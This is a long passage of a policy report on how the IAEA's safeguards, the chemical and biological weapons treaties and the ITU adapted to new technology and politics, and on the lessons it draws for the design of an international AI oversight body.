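Under Article IX of the IAEA's statute, its founding treaty, members can hand nuclear material to the agency, which stores and guards it and supplies it to other members for peaceful projects. Article XII lets the agency require a state it assists to deposit any surplus plutonium or enriched uranium, so that the state cannot stockpile it. The plan grew out of a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower. By 1958, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, politics and technology had changed so much that the agency could not begin some of its main tasks. Suppliers were soon dealing directly with buyers, as when Canada and the United States sold power reactors to India.

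The agency's inspections, which it calls safeguards, also started slowly. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency put off setting up a safeguards division. The Board of Governors, the small group of states that runs the agency between annual conferences, rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. The first general rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. They gave a government at least a week's notice of most inspections and let it reject any inspector. In 1963 the Board extended the rules to reactors of every size without a dissenting vote. Fischer suggests that India stopped objecting because the change let the agency inspect the reactors India was buying.

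The biggest change came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency's statute predated the treaty, and its drafters had planned mainly for inspections of single plants and fuel supplies. But Article III of the statute also lets the agency apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request, so the agency could take on the new job without an amendment. A similar clause in an AI body's founding treaty would let states give the body new inspection work through later agreements among themselves.

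### What the standard agreement assumed

Each state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes its own safeguards agreement with the agency, based on a standard text from 1971. The state reports its nuclear material, and inspectors check the reports by measuring the material and using cameras and seals. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 15. It should hold 105. If inspectors measure 104.9, the gap is probably a measurement error, but if they measure 95, the state has to explain the missing ten kilograms.

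This method works only for material that inspectors know about. The standard agreement covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. But it confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants, and Fischer considers its limits on access inside plants even tighter than the earlier ones. So in practice the agency assumed that a state seeking a bomb would take material from a declared plant. In 1971 that was fairly reasonable, since few countries could build an enrichment plant, let alone hide one.

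A similar assumption had already failed by 1981. Inspectors knew how much fuel went into Pakistan's Karachi reactor as long as the fuel came from Canada, where it was already under safeguards. Then Pakistan learned to make its own fuel. The agency asked for extra checks, and Pakistan replied that its agreement did not provide for them. The director general told the Board that he could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from the plant, and reported a similar problem at a reactor in India. Under pressure, both governments eventually accepted more checks.

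The 1971 text also contains an exemption that has outlasted the plans behind it. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards to power warships, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear engines. While states were negotiating that treaty, Italy was reportedly planning a nuclear-powered naval vessel, and the Dutch navy was interested in nuclear submarines. Almost 20 years passed without further word of either plan. In 1987 Canada announced that it would buy nuclear submarines, which would have made it the first state to use the exemption, but it dropped the plan in 1989. An AI treaty that exempted military systems to satisfy a few governments could keep the exemption long after those governments had lost interest.

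### What inspectors had missed in Iraq

Iraq had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1972. Inspectors came twice a year to check the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors. In April 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons work. Inspectors could now go anywhere without notice, take samples and copy documents.

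In June 1991 Iraqi officials refused entry to a site to inspectors, who saw lorries carrying away parts of machines for enriching uranium with electromagnets. The United States had used this technique in the Second World War and abandoned it as inefficient. In September an inspection team spent four days stuck in a car park after refusing to give up documents it had found. By the end of October, seven inspections had revealed three secret enrichment programmes and work on a bomb design. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons, estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a nuclear device within as little as 12 to 18 months.

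All the weapon-usable material that the agency had been checking before the war was still there. The inspectors had done the job their rules described, while Iraq built most of its weapons programme outside those rules. Fischer worked for the agency for decades and it published his history, so his account may favour it. Iraq's own documents, which the agency obtained in 1991 and 1995, support his account of the hidden programme.

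According to reports from 1995, Iraq had also planned to wait until inspectors had made one of their twice-yearly visits, then seize the safeguarded fuel from its French and Soviet reactors and make a single bomb before they came back. If a bomb takes 25 kilograms of material and a country keeps 15 at each of two reactors, the country has enough for a bomb, but inspectors who set a separate timetable for each reactor would see neither as urgent. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake by setting a compute threshold for each data centre, because a developer can split a training run between two.

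### Which changes needed new consent

The Board now has 35 members. The statute reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, in the world and in each region, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, so it could respond to Iraq without unanimity. Its members first had to work out how much the existing agreements allowed.

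| Change | Year | Authority | What a state still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspections, including at undeclared places | 1992 | Existing agreements | Let the inspectors in |
| Earlier notice of new nuclear plants | 1992 | Existing agreements, with revised detailed arrangements | Accept the revised arrangements |
| Environmental samples at places inspectors could already visit | 1995 | Existing agreements | Nothing new |
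| Reports on, and access to, places without nuclear material | 1997 | Additional Protocol | Sign the protocol and bring it into force |

In February 1992, about eight months after the first discoveries in Iraq, the Board affirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection when it had reason to think that a state had not declared everything. The Board could move this quickly because the 1971 text gave the agency broader powers than it had been using. The text already provided for special inspections and covered undeclared material, so no parliament had to approve anything.

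North Korea soon tested the Board's interpretation. Samples that inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Board's interpretation, the refusal was a clear breach that the Board could report to the Security Council, but this did not get inspectors into the sites.

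The rule on new plants also needed some cooperation from governments. Under the old arrangements, a government normally had to send the design of a plant only 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. The Board asked for the design as soon as the government decided to build. Iran accepted the new deadline in 2003 and suspended it in 2007.

The agency's staff then drew up a longer programme and separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal authority. In June 1995, four years after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board let them start on the first group. Change was not always quick even under existing authority, because states still argued about what that authority covered.

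The remaining measures needed new consent because the standard agreement covered nuclear material, and a factory that makes parts for enrichment machines may contain none. A committee of member states negotiated the text of the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement, and the Board approved it in May 1997. The IAEA credits Hans Blix, then its director general, with providing the framework through his analysis of the lessons of Iraq.

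A state with the protocol in force must also report its uranium mines, certain equipment factories, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the aim as assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. The founders of an AI body could avoid having to seek states' consent a second time by giving its inspectors access from the start to chip stores, cloud providers and research teams, as well as declared training runs.

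### Learning more from the same visit

Environmental sampling let inspectors detect more, though it did not always give them access to more places. Handling uranium releases particles too small to see, which settle on walls and equipment. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the dust. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope bomb-makers need. If an operator has declared enrichment up to 5% and the laboratory finds particles enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the difference.

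Suspicious particles found by sampling may have an innocent explanation, or at least a different one from what inspectors suspect. Some of the highly enriched uranium particles that the agency found in Iran in 2003 had arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan. Sampling is also much less useful when inspectors don't know where to look, although it can cover more than a single building. In Iraq, inspectors tested the main rivers, lakes and canals twice a year for traces of hidden nuclear plants, and had found none by the end of 1996.

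The agency now collects samples routinely. It took nearly 1,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

An AI inspectorate would have no radioactive dust to sample, but it could gain in the same way from better tests of a model it already had the right to examine. Its founding treaty would have to allow new tests. A list of permitted tests would limit inspectors to the methods known when the treaty was written. The treaty could instead let them use any method suited to the purpose, with protection for trade secrets, so that they could adopt new tests without another negotiation.

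### Who accepted the new duties

The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force as of 30 June 2025, 28 years after the Board approved the text. That is about three-quarters of the 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement, a high share for a voluntary measure. But Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement and no protocol at the end of 2024.

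Brazil is one of them, and according to Hiroshima for Peace it opposes making the protocol a standard part of safeguards. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* records that Algeria signed one in February 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. Iran told the agency it would stop applying the protocol from 23 February 2021, according to KVIA.

For 31 states without a protocol, the agency could conclude only that declared material stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Energy Jobline (2025). It could have drawn the same conclusion about Iraq before the war. Most of these states are probably hiding nothing, but if one is hiding something, the agency is less likely to find out.

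The Board has also found a way to press states that keep an outdated text. Many countries with little nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual checks. In 2005 the Board decided that the original version was a weakness and approved a stricter one, but each state still had to agree to the change. The IAEA now refuses to draw any safeguards conclusion for states that keep the original. It reports that in 2024 four states switched and two gave up their protocols, leaving 15 with the old text. The update was still incomplete after 19 years, even though it mostly concerned states with little at stake.

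### Iran in 2026

A broader mandate cannot guarantee inspectors access, as Iran shows. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. By that November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In the quarter before the Board's meeting in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

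The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. It should check such material every month, but it has not verified this stock since the bombing in June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began.

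Iran's old safeguards agreement already legally requires it to admit inspectors, so another amendment or protocol would hardly help. Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack again, and that others might misuse what inspectors learn. Western governments call this stonewalling, and the agency has said it could return at short notice. The agency cannot force its way in. It can only report to its members and the Security Council, which decides on sanctions or military action (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

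States could have the same fear about an AI body. Its inspectors would need to know where a country's largest data centres are and how they work, and a rival could use that information to sabotage the centres. If some members attack sites that others have opened to inspectors, states will have less reason to open theirs.

### An amendment that has waited since 1999

Members have amended the IAEA's statute three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and each amendment concerned the make-up of the Board. A fourth amendment would enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 members. The agency's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, approved it on 1 October 1999, but it is still not in force.

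Under Article XVIII, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of them have accepted it through their own constitutional procedures, and a state that objects can leave. This is a hard majority in Bélanger and Morin's terms. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) reports that only 68 of the required 120 states had accepted that amendment by June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, which makes 70. At the recent rate of about two a year, the remaining 50 acceptances would take another 25 years. The IAEA's legal office points out that the target also rises whenever enough new members join.

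China, Russia and the United States have not accepted the amendment. A larger Board would slightly dilute their votes, so they have little to gain from it. But most of the missing acceptances must come from smaller countries, some of which could expect to serve more often, so neglect probably explains more of the delay than opposition does. The IMO's old safety amendments stalled for a similar reason. If an AI body's board reflected the leading AI countries of its founding year, the board's membership could be even harder to update than the body's inspection methods. The IAEA's statute partly avoids this problem by having the outgoing Board choose each year which countries count as the most advanced.

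### Waiting for failures

Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance in normal times and gave it more to do after something went wrong. They strengthened safeguards after the discoveries in Iraq, and they gave the agency a larger role in reactor safety after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. States adopted a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and it entered into force a month later.

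The rules also changed for reasons other than crises. The Board extended them to large reactors in 1963 because countries wanted to trade in them, and it tightened the text of the small quantities protocol in 2005 without a comparable disaster. These changes were narrower than the ones after Iraq and required less of powerful states.

An AI body would be taking a serious risk if it waited for a failure like the one in Iraq before it adapted. The IAEA learned what it had missed only because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors with almost unlimited rights. Without the invasion, the programme might have stayed hidden until Iraq had a bomb. A failure of AI oversight could also stay hidden, or do great damage before anyone could respond.

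Founders could try to produce smaller failures on purpose. A few members could volunteer to hide a harmless training run, and inspectors would try to find it. If they failed, the treaty could require the board to review its inspection rules within a fixed time. States might refuse to show how well they can hide things, so the exercise would probably have to start with companies or with members that have no frontier developers.

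## Case history: chemical and biological weapons bans and new science

New chemistry and biology can produce weapons that were unknown when states agreed to ban chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, cover such weapons by banning substances according to their intended use. Neither ban has needed new wording since. The chemical convention created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), while the biological convention has only a handful of staff to serve its meetings. The two treaties therefore show how the same kind of ban works with and without an inspectorate.

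### A broad ban and a set of lists

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical, and the ingredients used to make it, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. If a chemist invents a new nerve agent for use in war, it will be illegal from the start, without states having to meet to add it to a list.

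The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds the most dangerous, such as sarin and mustard gas. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. But they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to their introductory note in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex* (2019).

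Inspectors need lists because a factory manager can report how many tonnes of a named chemical the plant made last year, and cannot declare everything that somebody might misuse. But the lists go out of date when chemists make something new. A government that makes a few kilograms of an unlisted poison and calls the work defensive research does not have to report it under the rules for listed chemicals.

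Drafters can slow this down by listing families of chemicals. An entry gives the core structure of a molecule and the side groups that may vary, and every combination counts as listed unless the entry exempts it. If three positions can each take ten different groups, one entry covers 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 chemicals. Chemists may never have made most of them.

States can disagree about what a permitted purpose includes, which is a weakness of bans based on purpose. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system, and more than 120 hostages died. It was unclear whether this counted as law enforcement, which the convention permits. The convention's members did not adopt an understanding against using such aerosols for law enforcement until December 2021. The director-general, who heads the OPCW's staff, said that advice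 from its scientists over the years had been valuable on this subject, according to OPCW (2022). The ban's wording had not become outdated, but members still needed a way to decide what it meant.

### Changing the lists

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to pass. Under Article XV, a majority of all members must vote for it, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. With 193 members, that means at least 97 votes in favour and 97 ratifications. The amendment then binds everyone, including states that abstained.

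A simplified procedure covers technical and administrative changes to the annexes, including all changes to the lists of chemicals. The drafters excluded some matters from it, such as the rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice. The table shows the procedure's steps with the dates from its first use, on a proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

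| Step | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A member proposes a change | – | 16 October 2018 |
| The director-general evaluates it | 60 days | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council, a group of 41 members, makes a recommendation | 90 days from receiving the proposal | In favour, 14 January 2019 |
| Any member may object | 90 days | One did |
| If anyone objects, the full membership decides | Its next session | Adopted, 27 November 2019 |
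| The director-general notifies members | No set limit | 10 December 2019 |
| The change takes effect for all members | 180 days, unless the Council or the members choose another period | 7 June 2020 |

A single objection stops automatic approval, whereas in shipping more than a third of governments normally have to object. The proposal then goes to the annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus, so one government cannot veto it. Nobody can opt out of the result, so the OPCW avoids the differing obligations that have developed among members of the Stockholm Convention.

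The objection delayed the change by roughly eight months. Without it, the change would have taken effect in about October 2019, a year after the proposal.

### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia. A former Soviet scientist had already described these agents publicly. Before the members' 2013 review conference, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had mentioned that account but said it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

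The agent was not yet on any list when OPCW staff travelled to Britain to investigate. They reported on 12 April 2018, 39 days after the attack, and their laboratory results confirmed the chemical's identity. In late June two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). The inspectors confirmed the agent in that case too.

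The gap in the lists kept Novichoks out of the routine system of declarations and inspections for two decades, but it did not make the attack legal or stop the OPCW from identifying the weapon. It's hard to know whether listing them earlier would have prevented anything, because a government that planned a murder might have left them out of its declaration.

The Executive Council backed the three countries' proposal in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus without breaking it, according to Canada's envoy, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Chemical arms group agrees to ban Salisbury attack poison* (2019). A member then objected within the 90 days. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) does not name the member, but the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes Russia as the state that initially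 opposed the proposal.

Russia had proposed its own list in November 2018, and a member objected to the outcome of the Council's discussion of that list too. The four governments held consultations during 2019, and Russia submitted a revised version in September (OPCW, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). In November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. These were the first changes to the lists since the convention took effect 22 years earlier.

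The objection seems to have worked as a bargaining tool. Russia probably could not have won a vote, but it could delay the other side's proposal until members also accepted its own. The deal required fairly little of everyone, because it only added more poisons to the list. In a dispute over AI, a state that held up a new safety test might ask for something much worse in return, such as an exemption for its own developers.

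The new list took effect 27 months after the attack and proved incomplete within about ten weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, apparently with a type of Novichok that the additions did not cover. One of the 2019 entries named a single chemical instead of a family, so its close relatives stayed off the list, although using them to kill someone was still illegal.

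### Advice that arrives early

The Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who advise the director-general and, through that office, the OPCW's members. It reports before each review conference, where members meet about every five years to consider how the convention is working. The director-general can also set up temporary working groups under the board, each to study one subject. Earlier groups studied verification, education, and the overlap between chemistry and biology. The OPCW says the results included better laboratory capabilities and a new advisory board on education.

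The board noticed AI early. In 2012 it pointed out that chemical databases were growing. In 2018 its report gave AI and related methods their own section and recommended that the OPCW keep assessing them. A workshop followed in June 2022, and in 2023 the board recommended close monitoring of AI in chemistry. The director-general announced a working group on AI in July 2024. Its 15 members, from 14 countries, worked through 2025 and reported in March 2026.

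This sequence, set out in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is consistent with the weak statistical link Laurens and colleagues found between formal advice and treaty change. The board anticipated the subject more than a decade ahead, but until 2024 its advice led mostly to further study. That was reasonable while AI had little effect on chemistry, but an organisation used to reviewing a technology every five years may not notice when it needs to act.

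The working group's 16 recommendations are more concrete. The group wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, build a system that turns old declarations into searchable data for experts to check, and draw up a list of signs of AI misuse. It also wants OPCW staff to explore using AI to map chemicals that resemble known agents and ways to make agents without listed ingredients. If that works, members could extend the lists before an attack instead of after one. The same kind of software could help an attacker find gaps in the lists, so the OPCW would have to guard the results closely.

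It is too soon to say how many of these recommendations the OPCW will carry out. The group's position wasn't entirely secure, since it had a one-year mandate and relied on funding from the European Union and the United States. Its members concluded that no single, time-limited assessment could be enough at the current pace of change. An AI body would need a permanent version of the group, with its own budget.

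### Seven years and out

The OPCW normally limits its professional staff, including inspectors, to seven years of service. The rule opens posts to people from more countries and brings in staff with recent technical training. The most common complaint is that the organisation loses experienced people. If hiring is steady, a seventh of the staff leave each year, and current staff have served three and a half years on average. An inspector who joined in 2018, the year of the Salisbury attack, would normally have had to leave by the end of 2025.

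Much of what departing inspectors know concerns rare events, such as collecting evidence after a poisoning while two governments accuse each other of lying, and is hard for new recruits to learn from a manual. The AI working group thought that better handling of declarations could improve the OPCW's institutional memory. A database would keep the records, but not the judgement of the people who handled them. It is difficult to measure how much competence the OPCW has lost through the rule, because nobody can observe how it would have done with permanent staff.

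For an AI body, a seven-year limit looks too long for some jobs and too short for others. Knowledge of how to test the newest models could be out of date within a year or two, while skill in negotiating access to a reluctant country's data centres might take a decade to build. Founders could set different limits for each kind of post. They should also consider where inspectors go next, because an inspector who must leave soon, and whose most likely future employer is a developer, has a reason not to annoy developers. Career posts or a paid waiting period before taking a job in the industry would remove some of that pressure.

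### The same kind of ban without inspectors

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies whatever an agent's origin or method of production, so it covers a virus designed with AI as well as anthrax. Member states have repeatedly affirmed at review conferences that the ban covers new scientific developments.

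No organisation is responsible for checking that members of the Biological Weapons Convention comply with it. Members exchange information about their laboratories, hold review conferences every five years, and can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, have vetoes. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the convention, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, rather than any mechanism in the treaty, exposed it.

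Members of the Biological Weapons Convention started negotiating a verification protocol in the 1990s. In 2001 the United States said it could not accept the result, partly because inspections might reveal companies' proprietary information. The talks stopped because they required consensus. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, argues in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025) that they could have continued without that rule, as several delegations wanted. That is true, but a protocol without the United States would have left one of the world's largest biotechnology industries uninspected.

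The Biological Weapons Convention has a permanent staff of about four people, compared with several hundred at the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons ban. At the talks of December 2025, an intern edited the live draft while delegates proposed amendments to each other's amendments. Since 2022, the annual meetings of members have done little more than set dates, because Russia's objections over the role of observers have kept the members from adopting rules of procedure.

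### Sixty days in four years

The 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and asked it to recommend two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to promote cooperation. The group had about 60 working days for substantive work over four years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates spent some of that time in August 2026 reopening the first paragraph that they had already agreed on informally, and working out whether "biannually", in texts from 2011 and 2016, meant twice a year or every two years. When the chair split the work among parallel groups, some one-person delegations couldn't follow them all.

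By the end of that session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, up from around half in December 2025, but agreement on any part lapses if they cannot agree on the whole. The unsettled issues included the role of consensus in the new bodies and economic sanctions, on which states have disagreed for decades. Iran and Russia had raised most of the recent objections, and the United States held out on who could pay into a trust fund. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process risked imploding, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

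The group entered its last scheduled week, 7 to 11 December 2026, without an agreed report. Even if the group agreed on the full draft, that would not create an inspectorate. The draft provides for a science mechanism, based partly on the OPCW's advisory board, and for further talks on verification. The mechanism's experts would report every year, and the next review conference, in 2027, would have to take up the group's recommendations. The chair has warned that anything not ready for use at that conference might have to wait for the following one, in 2032.

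Reviews every five years let members regularly ask whether a treaty still works, and they gave the OPCW's scientists a deadline to write for. But they are a poor way to make urgent changes, particularly if one unwilling state can use up the whole meeting. An AI treaty with the same calendar would have had no scheduled review between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2026. Its founders could let the staff or a minority of members call an early review.

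### What AI could borrow

The biological ban may still have done some good. Biological weapons haven't spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and Guthrie gives the convention a major part of the credit. Its effect is hard to judge, since such weapons are also unreliable in battle, and without inspectors, countries could have them undetected.

Staff alone may not fully explain the contrast with the OPCW. States could agree to inspect chemical weapons partly because these usually require factories and large stocks, whereas someone can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample in an ordinary laboratory. AI resembles biology in this respect, at least after a model has been trained, because its weights fit on a few drives. AI developers also worry about trade secrets, as biotechnology companies did in 2001.

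The Salisbury case shows that applying a broad definition takes specialist work. Specialists had to travel to the site, take samples, and say with authority that an unlisted chemical was a nerve agent. The biological convention would forbid a new engineered disease just as clearly, but its support unit could not do any of this work.

The drafters of an AI treaty could separate the ban from the lists, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A broad rule would define which systems are forbidden, and a list or a compute threshold would determine only which developers must routinely report and admit inspectors. A developer that stayed just below the threshold would avoid routine reporting and inspections but would still be bound by the ban.

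The purpose test works badly for AI. It works for poisons because the people who make weapons intend harm, but an AI developer may intend none and still build a system that helps others cause it, or that its makers cannot control. The rule would have to refer to what a system can do, such as whether it gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. That wording would still apply when training became cheaper, but it would be harder to enforce than a ban on a nerve agent, which a laboratory can identify by matching the molecule to a known structure. A model that fails a capability test may pass it the next day with a better setup.

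An AI body would therefore need testers with the authority to decide new cases, and a way for developers and governments to appeal. States will be tempted to agree on a ban first and hire the testers later, since the ban is easier to agree on. The Biological Weapons Convention was agreed without a verification system, and its members have been trying to add one since the 1990s.

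## Case history: the telecommunication union from telegraph to internet

Twenty states founded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines, and it is now a United Nations agency with 194 member states. Its members have added rules for telephones, radio and satellites, so it has adapted to more new technologies than the younger bodies for ships, aircraft or nuclear material. But when ITU members tried to write rules that touched on the internet, at a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 states signed the new treaty and 55 did not.

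### Five technologies

According to ITU's own history, before 1865 telegraph clerks had to stop each message at the border and translate it into the next country's system. The founding convention set common rules for equipment, operation and prices. In 1875 the members moved everything specific or temporary out of the convention and into the attached Telegraph Regulations. The convention then lasted without revision until 1932.

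This division made it easy to add the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, and in 1885 the members added an article on it to the regulations. The article made five minutes the unit of charge and limited calls to ten minutes if other people wanted the line.

Radio got its own treaty. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia tried to send President Roosevelt a message from a ship, and an American shore station refused it because the ship's radio was of a different type and nationality. Germany called a preliminary conference the next year, and in 1906, 29 nations agreed on a radio convention in Berlin. They had the telegraph union's small bureau in Switzerland run it instead of creating a second organisation. The bureau opened a radio section in 1907 and served both treaties, which existed side by side for almost thirty years. In 1932 the telegraph and radio conferences met in Madrid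 at the same time and decided to merge.

| Technology | First international rules | What the members did |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1865 | Founded the union |
| Telephone | 1885 | Widened the telegraph rules, and added a technical committee in the 1920s |
| Radio | 1906 | Wrote a separate treaty, added a technical committee in 1927, and decided on a merger in 1932 |
| Satellites | 1963 | Widened the radio rules at a special conference, six years after Sputnik |
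| Internet | None specific to it | Set standards for modems and broadband, but left internet protocols and domain names to other bodies |

The founders of an AI body could copy the arrangement used for radio. If only some members wanted rules on a new danger, they could write a separate treaty and have the body's existing staff run it. Merging it with the original treaty would probably be slow, since the radio and telegraph treaties took 26 years to merge.

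ITU's members have found it harder to reform the organisation itself. Until 1989, each plenipotentiary conference (the main meeting of all members) replaced the whole convention, and every member then had to ratify the new one. *Constitutional Revision in the Specialized Agencies* (1968) notes that in 1965 the members asked a group of experts to draft a more permanent constitution. The members adopted one in 1989, but it never received the 55 ratifications it needed. A conference in 1992 adopted the version now in force.

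The conferences normally fix a date, one or two years ahead, for changes to take effect. In 1989 the members instead required a set number of ratifications, and the text never took effect, much like the shipping amendments of the 1960s. But the members also called the 1992 conference to rewrite the text, which may have given governments a reason to ignore the 1989 version.

ITU's members now often widen its work through resolutions, which need no ratification. The constitution still describes ITU's purposes in terms of telecommunications, but since 1998 members have taken up information technology in general. In November 2026 they passed their first resolution on lunar exploration, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026).

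### How the radio rules stay current

The Radio Regulations are a binding treaty of more than 1,000 pages on how countries share radio frequencies and satellite orbits. They allocate each band of frequencies to one or more services, such as broadcasting or navigation. A board of 12 people interprets them and settles disputes. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) counts seats on this board among the most powerful in the organisation.

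World conferences revise the regulations every three to four years. Each conference proposes the agenda for the next one, and the ITU Council, a group of 48 member states, confirms it. Between conferences, study groups of engineers from governments and companies work out whether a new service can use a band without disrupting the services already there. Delegates therefore have several years of technical work to draw on when they decide a question.

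A decision on 5G mobile networks shows how long this takes. In November 2015 a conference in Geneva asked for studies of frequencies between about 24 and 86 gigahertz and put the question on the agenda for the next conference, in 2019. The lowest of these frequencies were the most contentious because weather satellites measure water vapour at 23.6 to 24 gigahertz, where the natural signal is very faint, and a phone mast transmitting just above that band can swamp it. In November 2019 the conference in Sharm el-Sheikh opened 24.25 to 27.5 gigahertz to mobile networks and limited how much power their equipment could leak into the satellites' band. The limit becomes stricter for base stations that start operating after 1 September 2027. The revised regulations took effect on 1 January 2021, a little over five years after the question went on the agenda.

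Technical specifications can take even longer. ITU's members unanimously approved the specifications for third-generation (3G) phones in 2000, after more than ten years of work. Japan launched the first 3G network the following year.

Because the conferences take place on a fixed schedule, members can start work on revising the rules without first having to agree that they need revising. But a problem that appears just after one conference misses the agenda for the next, which is already set. On a strict four-year cycle, members might not decide on it for almost eight years. An AI body could keep the fixed schedule and advance agenda but meet every six months, which would cut the longest wait to about a year. Its engineers would then have only six months for each study, so the method would suit narrow questions, such as whether a particular safety test still works.

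### Rules for telephone monopolies

The telephone side has no such cycle. Its main treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, dates from 1988, when most countries had a single telephone company, usually state-owned. The companies at each end of an international line agreed on a price per minute, called the accounting rate, and shared it. Suppose the rate was $1, split equally. If callers in country A made 100 million minutes of calls to country B, and callers in B made 60 million minutes to A, A's company owed $50 million and B's owed $30 million, so A's company paid the $20 million difference.

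This system makes little sense for the internet, where networks exchange data under private contracts and nobody bills by the minute. The 1988 regulations survived partly because they let countries authorise "special arrangements" outside the standard rules. Some participants in a recent review argued that internet traffic depends on this clause, according to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). The clause worked like the escape clauses in trade agreements. It let companies build something new without a change to the treaty, but it also made much of the treaty irrelevant to them.

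Members disagree about whether anyone still uses the regulations. According to the same report, one group of members surveyed operators in its region and found none that used them. A survey in another region found that operators referred to the regulations in contracts.

### The split in Dubai

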